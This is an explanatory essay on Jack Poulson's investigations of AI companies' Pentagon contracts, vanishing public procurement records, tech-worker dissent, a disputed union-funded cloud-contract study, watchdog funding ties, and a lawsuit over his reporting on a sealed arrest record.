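Companies have since dropped some of their public limits. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons and surveillance in 2025. That July, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of documents from these agreements, which the outlet obtained by suing.

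The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated exercises. Under an amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI engineers could also work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These agreements are much more direct evidence than the Thundercat deal that AI companies are military contractors, because the companies signed them and the military purpose is explicit.

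The headline values are less reliable. Poulson reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. OpenAI had received more, $3.5 million, from a little-noticed contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command.

OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", so outsiders can't check how these limits are enforced. Two other documents contained a Pentagon request that OpenAI minimize its models' refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

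Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and a federal judge overturned the decision in August. Google signed a classified deal but left a $100 million drone-swarm program. It cited a lack of resources, though Tom's Hardware noted that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed an ethics review had taken place before the withdrawal.

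The companies themselves still have trouble knowing how the military uses their products. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the models had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

The public records that Poulson relies on have become harder to use. In October 2024 he reported that the records of ECS Federal's $142 million Pavement contract and a related $52 million contract had disappeared from the government's databases. Tech Inquiry had kept copies. In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, Poulson reported that a defense official cited rules that allow agencies to withhold contracts for national security reasons, or when the agency is exempt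 from federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon wouldn't say which reason applied.

Poulson (2025) then found, in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, that readers needed a government account to see "other transaction" agreements, flexible deals that the Pentagon often uses for AI. Anonymous access returned the next day, 28 January. In late February 2026, the procurement website began redirecting visitors to another site, where he said they again needed an account, although the older data feed still worked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Pentagon deals are other transaction agreements, which the government leaves out of USASpending.gov, its easier-to-use public spending website.

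## How technology workers can dissent, and who supports them

Contract records have gaps that only people inside a company can fill. Poulson told Racket News that some of the findings he was proudest of depended on whistleblowers, although he thought people underrated what public records can reveal. His interviews cover four ways of objecting to military or surveillance work: resigning publicly, leaking anonymously, organizing with colleagues and investigating from outside.

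### Resigning, leaking and organizing

When Poulson left Google in 2018, he told The Intercept that someone with a serious ethical disagreement should resign. At least three years later, he told Maaser that organizing built power and was "one of the more sustainable paths." He said that employees who organize don't have to put their names on anything and can share information with the press anonymously. He wanted people who support whistleblowers to discuss organizing more.

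Poulson didn't say he had dropped his earlier rule, and the two views can be compatible. Resigning stops a person from contributing to the work whether or not the company changes, while organizing is a way to change the company and needs people who stay. An employee could organize first and resign if that failed, but Poulson didn't tell Maaser how long to wait before resigning.

Poulson's own experience shows why people keep quiet. He took no part in the 2018 protests against Project Maven. He told Maaser that he had just "stood up fairly strongly" in academia against the redirection of public money into private intellectual property, and he wanted to make sure he still had a career. Protesting once is one thing, he said, but "doing it twice is a bit harder." Maaser recalled that Poulson had also mentioned, on Michael Kwet's podcast, the risk of looking like a hypocrite because he had been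 a DARPA contractor.

These reasons are understandable, but they make his 2018 complaint that his colleagues lacked solidarity over Dragonfly seem harsh. Some of those colleagues may have been in the position he had been in a few months earlier.

Poulson was more critical of senior employees. He told Maaser that many of those he knew, whom he didn't name, did nothing close to organizing and used "change from the inside" as an excuse. He asked how to stop people from getting away with this but didn't offer a way to identify them. A reasonable test is whether the person can name something they have done, or a decision that would make them leave. The privacy reviewers who resisted Dragonfly from inside Google would pass. Outsiders would find the test hard to apply, because an employee working against a project has good reason to hide it.

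Poulson learned of Dragonfly only because someone leaked it, but leaks can also leave the leaker's colleagues with less access to information. After the Dragonfly leak, Google cut off employees' access to documents about the project. After leaks from a staff meeting, it also stopped remote workers from watching the livestream on their own computers, according to The Intercept's sources.

Workers who speak up can be sued. Poulson told Racket News about an employee of Premise Data, a surveillance contractor that pays phone users to collect information. The employee allegedly blew the whistle to the Gates Foundation, one of Premise's major clients. Premise sued him, and he was still defending himself more than four years later.

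Organizing has also become less effective at Google. The 2018 letter helped end the company's part in Maven, but employees appeared to have little leverage when Beatrice Nolan reported on its new Pentagon contract in May 2026, perhaps partly because the Pentagon now buys from several AI companies and losing one matters less. That makes individual resignations look even weaker and suggests that workers may need to organize across companies. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm program may be an exception, if the ethics review was the real reason.

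### The right to know

Poulson wants technology workers to know what their work is for, to be free to refuse weapons and surveillance work, and to have a voice in whether their company takes it on. The employees who signed the Dragonfly letter similarly asked for "a seat at the table" and said they needed to know what they were building.

Employees can't refuse a use of their work that they don't know about. Having a voice is a larger demand than knowing or refusing, because it gives employees a share in decisions that also affect their colleagues and the public. It could mean anything from consultation to a veto, and Poulson doesn't specify which in the surviving interviews.

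The right is hardest to apply to general-purpose tools. Suppose an engineer improves translation software that her company sells through its cloud. A hospital uses it to talk to patients, and an army uses it to sort intercepted messages. She can't see either use, and her managers may not be able to either.

A right to information is of little use to employees if nobody at the company has that information. Poulson's own case was easier because, although his work on search might have ended up in Dragonfly without his knowledge, the executives planning the project could have told him. But Google learned what its customer was doing at the Mexican border only by asking, and Anthropic's chief executive didn't know whether the company's models had played a part in the school strike.

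A more workable version would cover what the employer knows or could find out by asking. A company can tell its engineers which customers it sells to, which uses it advertises, which uses its contracts forbid, and when those terms change. It could at least say whether it accepts classified contracts and describe the limits it has set on them. Engineers could then decide whether to stay, though they still couldn't judge a particular military operation. Even this version fails for open source software, which Poulson preferred to write as an academic, because anyone can download it without telling the author.

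Informing employees also puts more responsibility on them. By the standard of complicity Poulson applied to himself in 2018, an engineer who learns about a harmful use and stays is harder to excuse than one who never knew.

### The disputed cloud-contract study

Poulson told Maaser that unionizing was really important, but that workers' interests "can dramatically differ from the interests of the public." So he wanted coalitions that also included independent civil society groups. His most detailed example is his dispute with UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions.

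UNI commissioned Tech Inquiry to study governments' cloud computing contracts. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the foundation of Germany's Social Democratic Party, also pledged support. Poulson (2023) wrote in *How Watchdogs are Silenced* that the year-long contract with UNI was worth roughly $50,000, the most money Tech Inquiry had ever received.

In June 2022 one of UNI's members, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reached a deal with Microsoft. The company promised not to oppose union drives at Activision Blizzard, the game company it was trying to buy. CWA's president then told US regulators that the union supported the purchase.

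The Intercept (2022) reported that a UNI official later told Tech Inquiry, "we cannot be associated with this paper and its release". The official said that he would be fired, that he was acting on CWA's behalf, and that it would have been "much simpler" if the study had covered only Amazon. He pointed out that the contract made UNI the owner of the report, but said he didn't want to use that clause to bury it.

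UNI acknowledged killing the report but gave a different reason, that it was "not useful" to its campaign to hold Amazon accountable. It said the official had not made the decision and did not speak for the organization. CWA said that nobody at UNI had consulted it and that the official's comments "completely misrepresent" its position. The Intercept first reported that CWA had communicated with UNI about the study, but corrected this the next day because the official had not said that CWA directly instructed UNI.

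There is strong evidence that an official linked the decision to Microsoft. Poulson wrote in 2023 that he had hours of audio recordings, which would explain the detailed quotations in The Intercept. UNI's explanation also fits much of his account, since a study showing that Microsoft received more government money than Amazon would be unlikely to help a campaign against Amazon.

There is no comparable evidence that CWA asked for anything. Poulson's description of the funder as a CWA "affiliate" can mislead, because CWA belongs to UNI and doesn't control it. His accounts of the demand also differ. In March 2023 he wrote that Tech Inquiry could either remove Microsoft or hide who had paid for the report. That September, he mentioned only the demand to remove Microsoft to Racket News.

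Poulson told Racket News that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's Washington and Israel offices had both demanded that he remove all discussion of Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. He is the only source for this allegation. The Intercept named the foundation as a supporter of the study but reported no such demand. Poulson's March 2023 account of the dispute doesn't mention the foundation, and none of the three accounts includes a reply from it. He also said that a board member from the labor movement angrily resigned after he made the demands public, and that the board member later worked in partnership with CWA.

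Tech Inquiry published the study anyway, including the findings on Microsoft and Nimbus. In *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*, Poulson (2022) estimated that the United States and several allies had awarded $26.0 billion to Microsoft, $13.9 billion to Amazon and $5.0 billion to Google's parent, Alphabet, since 2018. More than 98 percent of the three companies' US federal awards came from military, intelligence or law enforcement contracts. He valued Nimbus at about $1.2 billion, more than all of Google's and Amazon's public contracts with the governments of Canada, the European Union and the European Free Trade Association combined. But he said it was unclear how much of Nimbus was for the military or intelligence.

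These totals are rough. Nearly half of the $28 billion for the United States comes from a CIA contract and a Pentagon contract that Poulson assumed the suppliers would share equally. The Pentagon hadn't yet awarded its contract, and the CIA had described its own only as worth "tens of billions". The equal split can't explain Microsoft's lead over Amazon, because it gives both companies the same amount, but it does account for most of Alphabet's total, as Poulson acknowledged. He was also surprised that US subcontracts, which he had emphasized in 2020, made little difference to the results.

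### Watchdogs, funders and whistleblowers

Poulson told Maaser that most nonprofit money comes from "the very tech billionaires that you're trying to critique", and that even the best case would be a donor like Pierre Omidyar. He added that nonprofits usually can't pay well, so even senior people at respected organizations keep moving to technology companies. He wanted small donations and, eventually, taxes on those companies to make careers in civil society possible.

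His 2023 report on watchdogs looked for the effects of these relationships at several organizations and included the replies he received.

| Organization | What Poulson reported | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Privacy Information Center | Received $1 million in the cryptocurrency of Ripple Labs, whose chairman was then on its board | Wouldn't name the donor, citing donors' privacy; said it takes no corporate sponsorship |
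| Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group | Used facial recognition on the January 6 rioters, in collaboration with the FBI, after criticizing the technology | Called it a "one-off"; wouldn't identify the software |
| Bellingcat | Used a Russian face-search service to identify soldiers and alleged spies | Said Russian journalists had done so first, and that it had refused an offer from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that sells to police |
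| Amnesty International | Partnered with C4ADS, a security think tank whose director called it a "beta test-bed" for Palantir | Said it reviewed the relationship when it learned of the connection in March 2022 and ended it in April |
| Democracy Now!, a progressive news program | Took money from the foundation of Rob Glaser, whose company sold facial recognition for Air Force drones | None after more than a year of requests |

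The Amnesty case is the most persuasive, because the organization agreed that the connection was serious enough to review and then ended the partnership. The other cases are better evidence of possible conflicts of interest than of money changing anyone's work. Poulson himself wrote that Democracy Now! "unambiguously opposes drone warfare", which suggests that Glaser's donations hadn't bought its support for drones. Citizen Lab's and Bellingcat's use of facial recognition raises a question about double standards, but doesn't show that a donor influenced them.

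The report also covered Tech Inquiry's own connections. Liz O'Sullivan joined its board after blowing the whistle on military drone work at Clarifai, the AI company where she worked. She later co-founded Arthur AI, which won a contract with the Pentagon's AI center. Poulson wrote that Tech Inquiry declined another nonprofit's offer to pass on money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin under the nonprofit's own name.

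He was equally suspicious of some well-known whistleblowers, and told Racket News that calls for more content moderation had helped bring them closer to American spy agencies. Yael Eisenstat, a former CIA officer who became a Facebook whistleblower, had praised the CIA on a panel as a place that "speaks truth to power." She and Frances Haugen, another Facebook whistleblower, later joined a council whose members included two former CIA directors and a former head of the National Security Agency.

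Eisenstat and Haugen sat on a council with retired officials, but that doesn't mean they took direction from the officials' old agencies, and Poulson doesn't say they did. He worries more broadly about which whistleblowers get help. He said well-funded nonprofits that favor content moderation now dominate support for technology whistleblowers in the United States. If so, an employee who objects to work for an intelligence agency might struggle to find backing, though he gave no example of someone these groups had turned away.

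Tech Inquiry was meant to carefully support rank-and-file workers who spoke out. Poulson told Maaser that serious support takes more resources than the group had, whereas investigative work needs mostly labor. His move to contract research was therefore partly due to a lack of money.

### Legal pressure on his reporting

No employer can fire an outside investigator, but the people he writes about can sue him. In September 2023, Poulson published a police report on the 2021 arrest of Maury Blackman, then chief executive of Premise Data. Prosecutors never charged Blackman, and a court had sealed the report in 2022.

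According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, someone claiming to represent Blackman asked Poulson to remove the article and suggested paying him. After he refused, a person with a very similar name sent a copyright complaint to the company hosting the document. Poulson said the complaint carried a fake signature in his name. In a lawsuit against former employees, Premise also demanded records of people's communications with him about the report. It isn't clear whether this exposed his source, but such demands could discourage other insiders from talking to journalists.

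In the fall of 2024, a San Francisco deputy city attorney told Substack and Poulson to take the report down, citing a California law that penalizes people for sharing sealed arrest records. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *City attorney tells journalist to unpublish articles about arrest report* gives the penalty as $500 to $2,500. Blackman sued Poulson, Tech Inquiry, Substack and Amazon Web Services for $25 million.

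Poulson seems to have said little about the case in interviews. He told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news outlet, that he had published the story for "transparency" about Premise's chief executive, Blackman, who argued that he lost his job because of the story. Sealing arrest records protects a real privacy interest, since it lets people who were never convicted move on. But Judge Christine Van Aken ruled in February 2025 that the First Amendment protected Poulson's reporting, noting that courts had treated the character of business leaders as a matter of public significance.

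The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Blackman v. Substack* on 29 September 2026. The police had released the arrest report without restriction, and the court also accepted Poulson's newsletter as a news publication, as Gougherty (2026) reported in *California court protects journalist's reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case*. The newsletter's recognition helps other reporters who publish on their own. According to Substack's *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (2026), the company would recover $240,000 in legal fees.

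Poulson had legal help that many independent reporters lack. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented him, as Noble (2026) noted in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO's Meritless Lawsuit*. The group defended him even though he had reported in 2023 that a venture capital firm started by one of the group's founders had invested in a company built on suicide-helpline conversations.

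The law the city cited has not been repealed, although officials didn't try to defend it when free speech groups challenged it in court, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A reporter without free legal help might have deleted the article when the first letter arrived.
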